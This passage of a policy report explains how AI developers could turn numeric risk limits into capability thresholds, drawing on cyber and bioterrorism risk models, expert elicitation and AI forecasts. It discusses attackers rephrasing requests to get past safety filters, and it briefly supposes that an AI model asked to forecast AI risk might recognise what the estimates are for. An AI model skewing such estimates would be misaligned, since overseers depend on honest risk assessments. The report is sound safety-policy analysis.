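SaferAI's researchers reply that developers already act on guesses about risk but don't publish them. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* points to nuclear power, where early estimates were poor but improved as experts published their methods and outsiders criticised them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) adds that a number is easier to prove wrong than a phrase. A prediction of "significant" harm is consistent with almost any outcome, but if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in cyber damage and actual losses barely change, analysts know that they must revise it.

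These are good reasons to publish estimates but weaker reasons to make them binding, because a company could also publish its numbers and learn from the criticism under the GovAI proposal. Unlike that proposal, a binding rule requires the company to act on its estimates while they are still poor.

Whether a fixed limit makes people safer depends on how the rule treats uncertainty. Murray, Barrett and colleagues hope to support claims such as "a score above X gives 90% confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion". If $1 billion were the limit, a capability threshold at that score would come too late, because the developer could already be 90% confident that expected damage exceeds the limit. A cautious developer needs a threshold at a score that gives 90% confidence that expected annual damage will stay *below* $1 billion. When estimates are poor, that score is much lower.

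Campos and colleagues build in some caution by asking for upper-bound estimates of what a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores companies against Campos and colleagues' framework, adds that threshold pairs should include safety margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. But for the risk that remains after safeguards, Campos and colleagues require only that the estimate be below the limit, and they don't specify how confident the developer must be. If a regulator set that confidence level in advance, poor estimates would lead to lower capability thresholds, which would give developers a reason to improve their estimates. Otherwise, a developer whose plausible estimates span a factor of ten could comply with the strict rule by picking the estimate that fits its existing threshold.

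## How is a capability threshold calculated from a risk threshold?

To calculate a capability threshold, an analyst works backwards from the added risk that the risk threshold allows. They work out how much a model could help each attacker before the total reaches that limit. The capability threshold is the test score at which models give that much help. Koessler and colleagues outline the procedure without numbers: a company defines its risk threshold, builds risk models, and identifies the capabilities that would push the risk above that threshold.

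### Specifying the limit

A limit such as "1% a year" is usable only once it specifies which harms count. In cybercrime, it matters a great deal whether the limit applies to one huge attack or to the sum of many small ones. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates the yearly total at about $500 billion, whereas the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak cost perhaps $10 billion at most. A limit on single large attacks therefore ignores most of the damage. Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to Mythos Preview would add $68 billion a year in damage, about 73% of it from phishing, email fraud and other high-volume crime. They compared this total with the $1 billion that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to a single incident, and they acknowledge that the two measures don't match.

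How strict a limit should be also depends on how many scenarios it covers. For rocket launches, US regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the permitted total roughly unchanged. An AI company that splits one limit on cyberattacks into several has to make each one stricter to keep the total the same.

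Koessler and colleagues suggest a period of 12 months for AI, to match the business cycle, but point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years, in which case a 12-month limit would not cover it. The area a limit covers is harder to restrict for AI than for other industries. One US nuclear limit covers people living within a mile of the plant, but an AI company's customers and their victims can be anywhere, so a limit for AI may have to cover the whole world.

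The limit also needs a rule for deciding which harms the model caused. The minimum is the "but-for" test from law, under which a harm counts only if it would not have happened without the model. That test alone would include too much, since a widely used model contributes slightly to a great many events. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest that a limit could cover only direct effects. Damage by a criminal who used the model would count, but harm to a worker whose job the model replaced would not.

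Where AI adds to an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in a common cause of death, such as heart attacks, kills far more people than the same rise in a rare one, such as shark attacks. The company then has to choose a baseline. Suppose a new model raises criminals' yearly chance of causing a $500 million attack to 4.2%. If the chance is 3.8% with the models already on sale and 3% without AI, the new model adds 0.4 percentage points by the first baseline and 1.2 by the second, so it breaks a one-point limit only by the second. They also warn against a baseline that includes models competitors are expected to release, because each company could then behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

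### Choosing the level

Regulators in other industries have chosen their risk thresholds in three main ways, according to Koessler and colleagues. Some based them on risks people already accept, such as the risk of driving. A few, mainly in shipping, weighed costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries.

Through copying, many regulators have come to limit one person's risk of death to one in a million a year, but they still disagree about disasters. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, a 100,000-fold difference. In the earlier invented table, where risk doubles with every ten points on Cybench, that difference would correspond to about 166 points, which is more than the test's full 100-point range. A company that borrows a limit from another industry can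 therefore justify almost any capability threshold unless it also explains why it chose that industry.

Part of the spread reflects a deliberate aversion to large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit is one in 100,000 a year for an accident with ten deaths, but one in a billion a year for one with 1,000 deaths. A rule based on expected deaths would allow the 1,000-death accident a hundred times more often than the Dutch limit does.

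Cost-benefit analysis would at least base the risk threshold on reasons specific to AI, and Koessler and colleagues think it may be necessary because no other industry offers comparable benefits. But AI's benefits are hard to measure. Maritime regulators took aviation as their model of a safe industry, used company revenues to measure its benefits, and calculated how much benefit justified one death. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since a scientific discovery can be worth far more to society than the company earns from it.

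A regulator can account for the cost of safeguards by loosening the risk limit when they are expensive, or by setting two limits. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce. Between the two, the company must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. A developer with two limits would derive two capability thresholds. It would have to apply affordable safeguards once a model reached the lower threshold, and enough safeguards to bring the risk below the upper limit once a model reached the higher one.

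### Building the risk model

A risk model starts from specific scenarios, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues define by attacker, target and method. Standard lists of these would give 560 combinations for cyberattacks, so they keep the ones most relevant given past incidents or expected AI abilities. They then break each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes.

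In one ransomware calculation in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, ten criminal groups each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $0.8 million of damage, for a total of about $102 million a year. The researchers then check the criminals' incomes. Ransoms would bring each group $2.1 million, or $210,000 a member before costs if the group has ten members, and the researchers consider this income plausible. This check is useful because it tests several inputs together, even when nobody can observe them separately.

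Estimating the chance of success usually requires its own small model. If an attacker must complete several steps, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. If either of two independent routes would work, the chance of success is one minus the chance that both fail. For example, an attacker with a 30% chance of getting in by phishing and an independent 20% chance of getting in through a software flaw has a 44% chance overall, so a model with only one route would understate the risk.

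Splitting an estimate into more steps doesn't always make it better. Anterola and colleagues multiplied eight probabilities for taking over a corporate network and got 8.4%. Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts at the simulated attack, which suggests 60% for what they treat as the same quantity. They don't resolve the sevenfold gap, and they use the 60% figure in their estimate of damage. Murray, Barrett and colleagues explain why such gaps can arise. Experts judging a whole task may allow for routes that a step-by-step model omits, and experts judging small steps may each imagine a different attack.

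Some risk models also do not point to a single test. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines an attack that would cause $100 billion in damage by cutting power to around 100 million people for roughly a week, and finds no single narrow technical bottleneck. A score on one set of hacking exercises would be a weak basis for a threshold for this attack, and the developer would have to combine evidence about several abilities.

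Finally, the developer has to scale the limit to the scenario. If the modelled attack accounts for only a quarter of the risk the limit covers, it can use only a quarter of the limit. Murray, Barrett and colleagues include this scaling among their steps for setting thresholds. Without it, a developer could comply by modelling only a small part of the risk.

### Estimating risk at several capability levels

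The risk model gives a capability threshold only if the analyst knows how its inputs change as AI models improve. Murray, Barrett and colleagues ask experts to imagine an AI model that can reliably solve a particular test task but nothing harder, and to estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group using it could develop a certain type of malware. They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty and draw a curve through the answers.

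A risk estimate for a single capability level can show that a model is too risky, but not where the capability threshold should be. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. It rises from 0.15% to about 1% if AI enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza and also helps with planning. That adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at about $100 billion. If a regulator's limit were 0.5% a year, the risk at this capability level would exceed it, but the estimate would not show whether the threshold lies at a further 2%, 5% or 8% of graduates.

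GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* also estimates the effect of only one increase in AI capability. If AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits, the median estimate of the chance of a $10 billion worm attack in 2026 would roughly triple. To set a capability threshold, an analyst would also need estimates for smaller shares of those attackers, such as a tenth or a twentieth.

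### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company's model may raise the chance of a $500 million cyberattack by at most one percentage point a year, compared with a world without AI. Criminals make 20 serious attempts a year. Uplift here means the increase in each attempt's chance of success, and two formulas connect it to the limit:

added yearly risk ≈ attempts per year × uplift per attempt

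allowed uplift per attempt = permitted added risk ÷ attempts per year

The allowed uplift is 0.01 ÷ 20 = 0.0005, or one extra success per 2,000 attempts. Experts then estimate the uplift from models with three different test scores.

| Test score | Uplift per attempt | Added yearly risk | Uplift that safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.0002 | 0.4 points | None |
| 60% | 0.0005 | 1 point | None, but no room is left |
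| 80% | 0.002 | 4 points | Three quarters |

The risk reaches the limit at a score of 60%, so that score is the capability threshold. A model that scores 80% gives four times the allowed uplift, so its safeguards must remove three quarters of that uplift. Anterola and colleagues calculate the required safeguard strength by the same kind of division, using dollars of expected damage.

Removing three quarters of the uplift is harder than blocking three quarters of harmful requests, because attackers can rephrase a blocked request and try again. If a filter blocks each request with 75% probability, about 68% of attackers will get through within four independent tries. The company would have to measure how much help determined attackers still receive after trying to get around the filter.

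The multiplication is a good approximation while the chances are small. If criminals have about a 3% chance a year without AI, the exact increase at a score of 60% is 0.97 points. The calculation also assumes that the number of attempts stays at 20, which is a more serious simplification. A useful model may also attract new attackers or let existing ones work faster. If attempts rose from 20 to 24, the extra four would add about 0.6 points even at the old success rate. That would leave only 0.4 points for uplift, and the capability threshold would fall below 40%. Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although better odds would presumably attract more attackers.

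The threshold also depends on how the company releases the model. Anterola and colleagues assume that a model anyone can download creates twice the exposure of one the public can use through the company's servers, because users can copy it and remove its safeguards. They have no measurements to support the factor of two. If it were right, the threshold for a downloadable model in the example would be about 45%, assuming uplift grows by a steady proportion between the tested scores.

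### How one uncertain input moves the threshold

The example assumes that criminals make 20 attempts, but the actual number is uncertain. If reasonable estimates run from 10 to 100, the threshold varies widely even with the same limit and the same expert estimates of uplift.

| Attempts per year | Allowed uplift per attempt | Added risk at a score of 60% | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
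| 10 | 0.001 | 0.5 points | About 70% |
| 20 | 0.0005 | 1 point | 60% |
| 50 | 0.0002 | 2.5 points | 40% |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 5 points | Below 40% |

A company and a critic could agree on the risk limit, the uplift and a model's test score of 60%, and still disagree about whether the risk is within the limit. If the company wants to release the model without further safeguards, it can assume ten attempts and report half the permitted risk, while the critic can assume 100 attempts and report five times the permitted risk.

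Real estimates are similarly uncertain. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that AI would have to increase cybercrime by about 2% to add $10 billion to their $500 billion baseline. But the baseline could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion, so a model that increased cybercrime by 5% could add as little as $5 billion, half of a $10 billion limit, or as much as $50 billion, five times the limit.

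Some of the disagreement about the number of attempts may come from different definitions of an attempt. If one analyst counts only attacks by organised groups and another counts every criminal who scans a company's network, the second will count more attempts, but a much smaller share of them will succeed. The two could still agree about the total risk. The risk estimate will be wrong if the company multiplies a broad count of attempts by an uplift that experts estimated for a narrow one, so the company should settle the definition before asking the experts.

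Past attacks can narrow the range further. With a success rate of 0.0015 before AI, 20 attempts a year imply a $500 million attack about every 33 years, and 100 attempts imply one about every seven years. An analyst who prefers 100 has to reconcile the higher rate of successful attacks with the historical record or accept a lower success rate. But past attacks can't show how much a new model will help attackers, so the uplift stays uncertain even when the baseline is sound.

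A company can also tighten its risk threshold without changing its capability threshold, even if every calculation is correct. Cutting the limit from 1 point to 0.1 has the same effect as multiplying the attempts by ten, so a company that made this cut and also lowered its estimate from 20 attempts to two would keep its capability threshold at 60%. Outsiders need to see the other inputs before and after to know whether a new limit has changed anything.

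### Adding a margin

If 0.0005 is the experts' median estimate for a score of 60%, then with a threshold of 60% there is about an even chance that the real uplift at that score exceeds the limit. The company can lower that chance by using a cautious estimate. Suppose the experts think the uplift at a score of 40% is probably 0.0002 but could plausibly be 0.0005. With 20 attempts, even the higher figure adds only 1 percentage point to the risk, so 40% would be a cautious threshold.

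Murray, Barrett and colleagues use a simulation that repeatedly draws a value for each input and calculates the risk each time. Using the worst plausible value for every input would be more cautious than most people intend, because the inputs are unlikely all to be at their worst together. With the simulation, a company could set its capability threshold at the highest score for which, say, 90% of the calculated risks stay within the limit. The researchers warn that their ranges describe uncertainty about averages and so probably understate the risk where a few rare attacks cause most of the damage, and they would model those attacks separately.

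The margin should depend on how much harm a mistake would cause. Koessler and colleagues favour a larger margin for severe and irreversible harms, such as deaths, than for injuries. However, a large margin requires safeguards for some models that would have been acceptable without them.

The test score needs its own margin. GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in two of ten attempts, and Anterola and colleagues calculate that its true success rate could be from 3% to 56%. Models also perform up to 59% better on that test when evaluators let them generate ten times as much text as they work. A company that tests with a small computing budget may therefore place a model below the threshold when a criminal willing to spend more could get it above. The rule should specify the number of trials and the computing budget as well as the score.

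### When to recalculate

In the worked example, doubling the number of attempts from 20 to 40 would lower the capability threshold from 60% to about 45%, even if the limit stayed the same. New software that doubled the uplift at every score would have the same effect, even without a better model. Stronger defences that halved the uplift could raise the threshold to about 70%.

Defences don't always reduce the estimated risk enough to justify raising a capability threshold. Anterola and colleagues left defenders' use of AI out of their $68 billion estimate. When they assumed that defensive AI would prevent half the damage from low-skill attacks, the total fell to about $43 billion, still far above their $1 billion reference. A threshold should rise only if the new estimate, including its margin, is within the limit.

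The number of attempts may also become harder to predict. Most risk models assume that people launch the attacks, so the number of criminals limits the number of attempts. Anterola and colleagues point out that if AI systems carry out whole attacks by themselves, the number of attempts could depend on what the AI can do instead. An estimate of 20 attempts a year could then be out of date within months.

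A company can't rely on total losses to reveal the change. Lukosiute and colleagues find that data on cybercrime are too incomplete to show a gradual increase caused by AI. They suggest more specific signs, such as AI-written code in malware samples, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in whom fraud operations hire. These signs don't directly provide a new number of attempts, but each could be a reason to ask the experts again.

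It would help to decide in advance how large a change requires a new calculation. In the example, a company could recalculate whenever its estimate of attempts or uplift doubled or halved, and at least once a year. The rule should apply to increases and decreases alike, because a company has more reason to notice that defences have improved than that attackers have multiplied.

A lower threshold can also affect models the company has already released. If the threshold fell from 60% to 45% because attempts had doubled, an existing model with a score of 50% would add about 1.3 points of risk a year, and safeguards would have to remove about a fifth of its uplift. The company could add safeguards to a model that runs on its own servers, but not to one that people had already downloaded. The margin for downloadable models therefore has to cover later changes in the number of attackers and the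 quality of their tools.

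## How reliable are the estimates that join the tiers?

The worked example used invented figures for uplift. Since 2025, researchers have asked specialists to estimate it through *expert elicitation*, a structured way of collecting probability estimates. Participants usually make estimates alone, discuss their reasons, and then estimate again. The main studies cover cyberattacks and epidemics, and a laboratory trial has since tested one set of predictions.

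### Test scores and cyberattacks

SaferAI's pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, covered one step of one attack, in which a criminal group tries to create malware and install it at a large American company. Forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. For each of five Cybench tasks, cybersecurity experts re-estimated that chance for a group whose language model could solve the task but nothing harder. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve these tasks.

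For the models of early 2025 the answer was 30–35%, and for a model that could solve nearly everything in Cybench it was 40–65%. The second range was wide mostly because two discussion groups disagreed. On the hardest task, three experts in one group answered 70% or 75%, because they thought many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. Two experts in the other group answered 38%. They thought self-contained puzzles are a poor guide to the messy work of building real malware.

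Suppose a company's risk limit allowed this step up to a 50% chance of success. The higher answers would put the capability threshold between the third and fourth tasks, which took humans about two and four hours. Even a model that solved the hardest task would be within the limit if the lower answers were right.

Five people in a two-hour workshop can't settle the matter. They had talked within their groups, so their answers are closer to two independent opinions than to five. Some of the disagreement came from the wording. Participants asked how well defended the company was and how long the criminals had, and they made different assumptions about whether the model could solve a task once or every time.

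SaferAI's later study of nine attack scenarios was more thorough. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate a complete model of ransomware attacks on small businesses. A full set was 50 estimates per expert, covering ten inputs at five levels of AI capability, each with a range and a rationale. The experts gave their estimates in two rounds.

The experts differed much less about probabilities than about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. For quantities, the disagreement grew as the tasks became harder. That is a problem for setting thresholds in advance, because those thresholds concern abilities that no model yet has.

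The experts' own ranges are also an uncertain basis for a safety margin. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's ought to report a wide range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08. Oddly, an expert gave the same estimate for one input at all five capability levels. If every input were like that, the estimated risk would never change, so there would be no capability threshold to find.

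Collecting these answers takes weeks or months, so for the other eight scenarios Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, which had both human and simulated estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were always within 15% of the human ones, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the researchers had specified that it could solve the easier ones too. If estimated risk goes up and down as capability rises, a single risk limit can correspond to several test scores.

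In two scenarios, espionage by governments and ransomware attacks on large companies, the simulated experts' estimates implied that the best AI of 2025 *reduced* the risk. This was partly because they expected AI tools to get in the way of skilled attackers. The rest of the reduction was an artefact of the ranges they gave. The baseline estimates included a small chance of very high values, and the simulated experts' narrower ranges cut these off, which lowered the average. So for these two scenarios, the method doesn't reliably show even whether AI raises or lowers the risk.

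### Test scores and epidemics

The largest study of biological risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters*, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, and 1.5% assuming AI had matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

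This estimate gives a yearly risk for a given test result, which is almost exactly what a two-tier scheme needs. A regulator that limits risk to 1% a year could conclude that safeguards must be in place before a model matches the virologists.

The study also produced one of the few estimates of what safeguards achieve. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. This fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against *jailbreaks* (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On these medians, the two safeguards together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But an AI developer controls only the first safeguard, and the estimate reflects what experts expect, since nobody had measured the effect of such safeguards on real attackers.

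Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey. This error doesn't by itself discredit the 1.5% estimate, which was conditional on the test result, whenever it came. But people who misjudged AI's test performance may also have misjudged how much AI would help an attacker.

A randomised trial provides partial evidence of how reliable these estimates are. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

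| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst predictions, even though they knew the work best. The trial itself was too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, since the two percentages represent about five people and about four. By a rough calculation, they are compatible with a true improvement of up to about seven percentage points.

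That is still below Righetti's proposed capability threshold, a ten-point rise in the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise a virus like influenza. If the three tasks are a fair substitute for that synthesis, the models of mid-2025 had not reached his threshold, although o3 had matched the virologists on their test. Two reasonable capability thresholds for the same danger would therefore have led to opposite decisions about the same generation of models.

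The trial had only a small effect on estimates of the risk itself. Parry and colleagues' respondents initially put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 made no change. The median fell to 0.2%.

Even the initial 0.3% is surprising, because the earlier panel had predicted 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, and AI had done so by the time of this survey. The comparison is loose because the respondents and the exact wording were different, but it suggests that experts' answers to a hypothetical question may not match what experts believe once the hypothetical has come true. A company that had set its capability threshold from the first survey would have relied on a fivefold increase in risk that doesn't appear in the second.

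### Two ways to build a risk model

Better elicitation would not help if the risk model combined the answers wrongly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a September 2026 paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, compares two designs. SaferAI's starts from scenarios and follows an attacker through the steps of each one. The other, from *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, starts from the wider system, including defences. Both use *Bayesian networks*, diagrams of linked factors in which the probability of each factor depends on those that feed into it, so the designs differ mainly in what their diagrams contain.

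The system-wide design can include defenders, whom SaferAI's cyber estimates mostly leave out, and is meant to calculate whether risk has crossed a threshold. But it needs many estimates. A factor that depends on ten yes-or-no inputs needs a separate probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of those inputs. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attacks that lead to better defences, which in turn change the attacks.

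Both designs have to account for correlated inputs. Suppose an attack has four steps, and experts think a new model is equally likely to be good at this kind of work, with an 80% chance of success at each step, or bad at it, with a 20% chance. The average chance per step is 50%, and multiplying that across four steps gives about a 6% chance that the attack succeeds. The correct answer is about 21%, because a model that is good at one step is good at the others. Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, according to the workshop paper. Murray and colleagues partly correct for this by linking every step to a test score and taking all the inputs for each simulated attack from the same expert.

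Treating linked steps as independent makes the estimated risk too low, and so does leaving out scenarios. Workshop participants thought that many current methods give only a lower bound on risk because they leave out scenarios. A lower bound can show that a model is too dangerous but not that it is safe enough, and a capability threshold derived from it will be too high.

Other errors make the estimates too high. Murray and colleagues leave out improved defences, and the trial's forecasters expected too much of AI. Nobody knows which errors are larger, and the usual check, comparing predictions with outcomes, isn't possible for catastrophes that haven't happened. The workshop paper recommends testing parts of a risk model instead, for example with randomised trials.

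It also proposes running several imperfect models side by side. Even if they disagree about the damage in dollars, they may agree that one safeguard would do more good than another. That would help a company decide what to work on first but not help much with setting thresholds, because the company needs to know how large the risk is to choose between a score of 40% and one of 60%.

### Forecasts made by AI models

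AI forecasts cost much less than expert panels, and they are now about as accurate as the best human forecasts on questions that researchers can check. In July 2026, a model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. That September, the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading models.

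According to the dashboard, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity has a 0.47% chance of happening by 2030 and a 6% chance by 2050. The individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). A few months earlier, a panel of human experts gave 2% on a similar question. The institute contrasts these figures with the 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades that it attributes to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei. Extinction should be less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity, so the disagreement is larger than the gap between the figures.

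Suppose a regulator capped the probability of such a catastrophe at 0.1% a year. The expert panel's 2%, spread evenly over the years to 2050, is about 0.08% a year, just under the cap. The dashboard's 6% is about 0.25% a year, and Amodei's 25% is about 1.1% a year if it covers 25 years.

The dashboard also links risk to capability. The models forecast the top score six months ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, and then estimate the risk again assuming faster progress than expected. If the score reaches the 75th percentile of their forecasts, their estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42, to roughly 0.7%. The institute can rerun this calculation at any time, which would suit a scheme that needs regular revision. But because the index measures general ability, a company could not use it to decide which dangerous skill needs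 a threshold or where to set it.

A good record on checkable questions is also weaker evidence of accuracy about an event in 2050 of a kind that has never occurred. The workshop paper points out that using AI models to estimate the risk from AI models is somewhat circular. A more capable model might recognise what the estimates are for.

### Is it possible to estimate these risks at all?

Sceptics doubt that more studies of this kind will help much. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) judged the research to be young, often speculative, and limited in its methods and transparency. The laboratory trial has since answered part of that objection, but major attacks are still too rare to provide a track record. Righetti gives an example from nuclear terrorism, where the analysts Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models but reached vastly different conclusions.

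Cybercrime is common but poorly recorded. Victims hide attacks to protect their reputations, and criminals don't publish their failures, so Murray and colleagues found little data on how often each step of an attack succeeds. The workshop paper adds that the baseline will become harder to observe as criminals adopt AI, because fewer attacks will be carried out without it.

One reply is that other fields estimate risks without a track record. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and argues that it should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This could improve estimates of severity, but a company would still need to estimate the probability, which is usually more disputed.

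Some of the missing evidence exists, but no single organisation has all of it. Developers can see how customers use their models, while security firms and governments know more about the attackers. Workshop participants worried that companies would not disclose a risk scenario if doing so could expose them to lawsuits. They suggested legal protection for good-faith reports and a neutral body like NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began because companies were reluctant to share data directly with regulators.

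Many of them would also publish the general structure of a risk model but show the detailed numbers only to trusted organisations. That is sensible where the details could help an attacker, but the public would then have to rely on someone with access to the full risk model to check whether a company's risk threshold is decorative.

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a different criticism, of capability thresholds that have no numbers behind them. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), though in their own names, and expect that superintelligent AI would most likely lead to disaster. They examined five developers' safety frameworks as of early 2025.

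In Collman and colleagues' account, a typical framework lists the foreseeable routes to catastrophe, sets a capability threshold for each, and prescribes safeguards for models that cross it. Harm could still come by a route nobody listed, from an ability the tests missed, or after a safeguard failed. None of the five frameworks put a probability on any of these. Continuing to build more capable models therefore implies confidence that the combined risk is low, and the companies hadn't justified that confidence. Anthropic, for example, acknowledged that highly persuasive AI might be dangerous but left it out of its commitments because it was not well enough understood. Collman and colleagues reply that a lack of understanding doesn't justify leaving it out, though a well-supported claim that the risk is below some percentage would.

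They want companies to put a number on their uncertainty, even if the number is a guess. In a two-tier scheme, guessing the probability of something nobody has thought of would have a practical use. A company that believed half of its total risk came from unlisted routes could use only half of its limit for the listed ones. If risk doubles with every ten points on a test, as in the earlier invented table, the capability threshold would fall by ten points. Nobody could verify the one-half estimate, but a company that makes no allowance for unlisted routes is in effect guessing zero, which is harder to defend.

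A similar reply applies to sceptics who prefer capability thresholds without risk estimates, since a company that states no number still decides how much risk to accept, without saying how much. That doesn't show that stating a number leads to a better decision. A company that relied on the virologists' forecast of 40% would have been as misled as one that asked them whether AI would help novices and heard "yes, a lot". But the trial showed that the forecast was roughly eight times too high, whereas people could have argued for years about what "a lot" meant.

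### How far do the errors move a threshold?

The evidence is best at the two ends of the calculation, where developers can measure test scores directly and there are some records of what common cybercrimes cost. The evidence for the steps in between is weaker. Estimates of how much practical help a test score implies depend on expert opinion, and the experts were wrong in the one case that a trial has checked. Estimates of how safeguards change the risk depend almost entirely on opinion.

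Attackers' intentions are even harder to estimate. Righetti estimates that in a given year about 0.3 in every million biologists with laboratory PhDs would try to make a virus for an attack, as would about 0.03 in every million other science and engineering graduates. There are too few past cases to check such figures, so his 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic is wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI's help and from 0.15% to 13% with it. He also gives a wide range for the deaths from a successful attack, from 100,000 to 10 million.

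Estimates of the *relative* increase agree more closely. Righetti's central figures rise sevenfold with AI, those of the 11 experts and superforecasters who reviewed his work rise sixfold, and the Forecasting Research Institute's first panel expected a fivefold rise. The studies assumed somewhat different AI capabilities, and all three estimates could share the same mistake. Still, much of the uncertainty about attackers and deaths affects the figures with and without AI equally, so dividing one by the other largely cancels it.

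Errors in these estimates don't cancel when the limit is absolute. Righetti valued the added deaths in his estimate at about $100 billion a year and compared that figure with OpenAI's definition of severe harm. His reviewers' median figures imply about half as many added deaths, or about $50 billion a year at the same value per death. A twofold difference is small for this field, but it is enough to put the same capability above or below the limit.

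Parry and colleagues' survey lets us calculate a capability threshold from real answers. It asked respondents to imagine that a future trial produced better results for novices with AI. The median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% a year if 5% of those novices completed the tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. Linear interpolation between these medians puts the capability threshold at a success rate of about 38% for a risk limit of 1% a year. Halving the limit to 0.5% lowers the capability threshold by more than half, to 15%.

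The problem is that individual answers vary widely. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or more even without assuming better results, so under a 1% limit they would demand safeguards for existing models. Another quarter put it at 0.005% or less. If they expected the same proportional increase as everyone else, their estimates would still be far below 0.5% when half of novices succeeded, and they would see no need for a threshold anywhere in that range. The answers moved closer together after respondents saw the trial results and each other's forecasts, but people can converge on a wrong answer.

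For limits of around 1% a year, the errors are therefore too large to show whether an existing capability threshold should go up or down. They would matter less under a much stricter limit. The most lenient limit that Koessler and colleagues found in other industries for an accident with 1,000 deaths was one in a million a year. A respondent who put the yearly risk of a far deadlier outbreak at 0.005% was already at 50 in a million. If AI doubled that, the added risk alone would be 50 times the limit. The comparison is rough, because limits in other industries often apply to a single site, while these estimates cover the whole world. But a regulator that adopted anything close to such a limit would not need to settle the experts' disagreement, because even on the optimists' figures it would have to require safeguards well before AI doubled the risk.

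## Has any developer stated a numeric risk threshold?

No developer appears to have stated a numeric risk threshold. None of the twelve company frameworks that SaferAI assessed in 2025 included a probability of serious harm that the developer would accept, and Anthropic and OpenAI did not add one in the policies they published in 2026. Several companies do state how much harm they would count as severe, and OpenAI reports that it estimates probabilities.

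### Twelve frameworks, scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which first appeared in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the companies that had kept their promise in Seoul to publish a safety framework. These included Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Six other signatories, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one.

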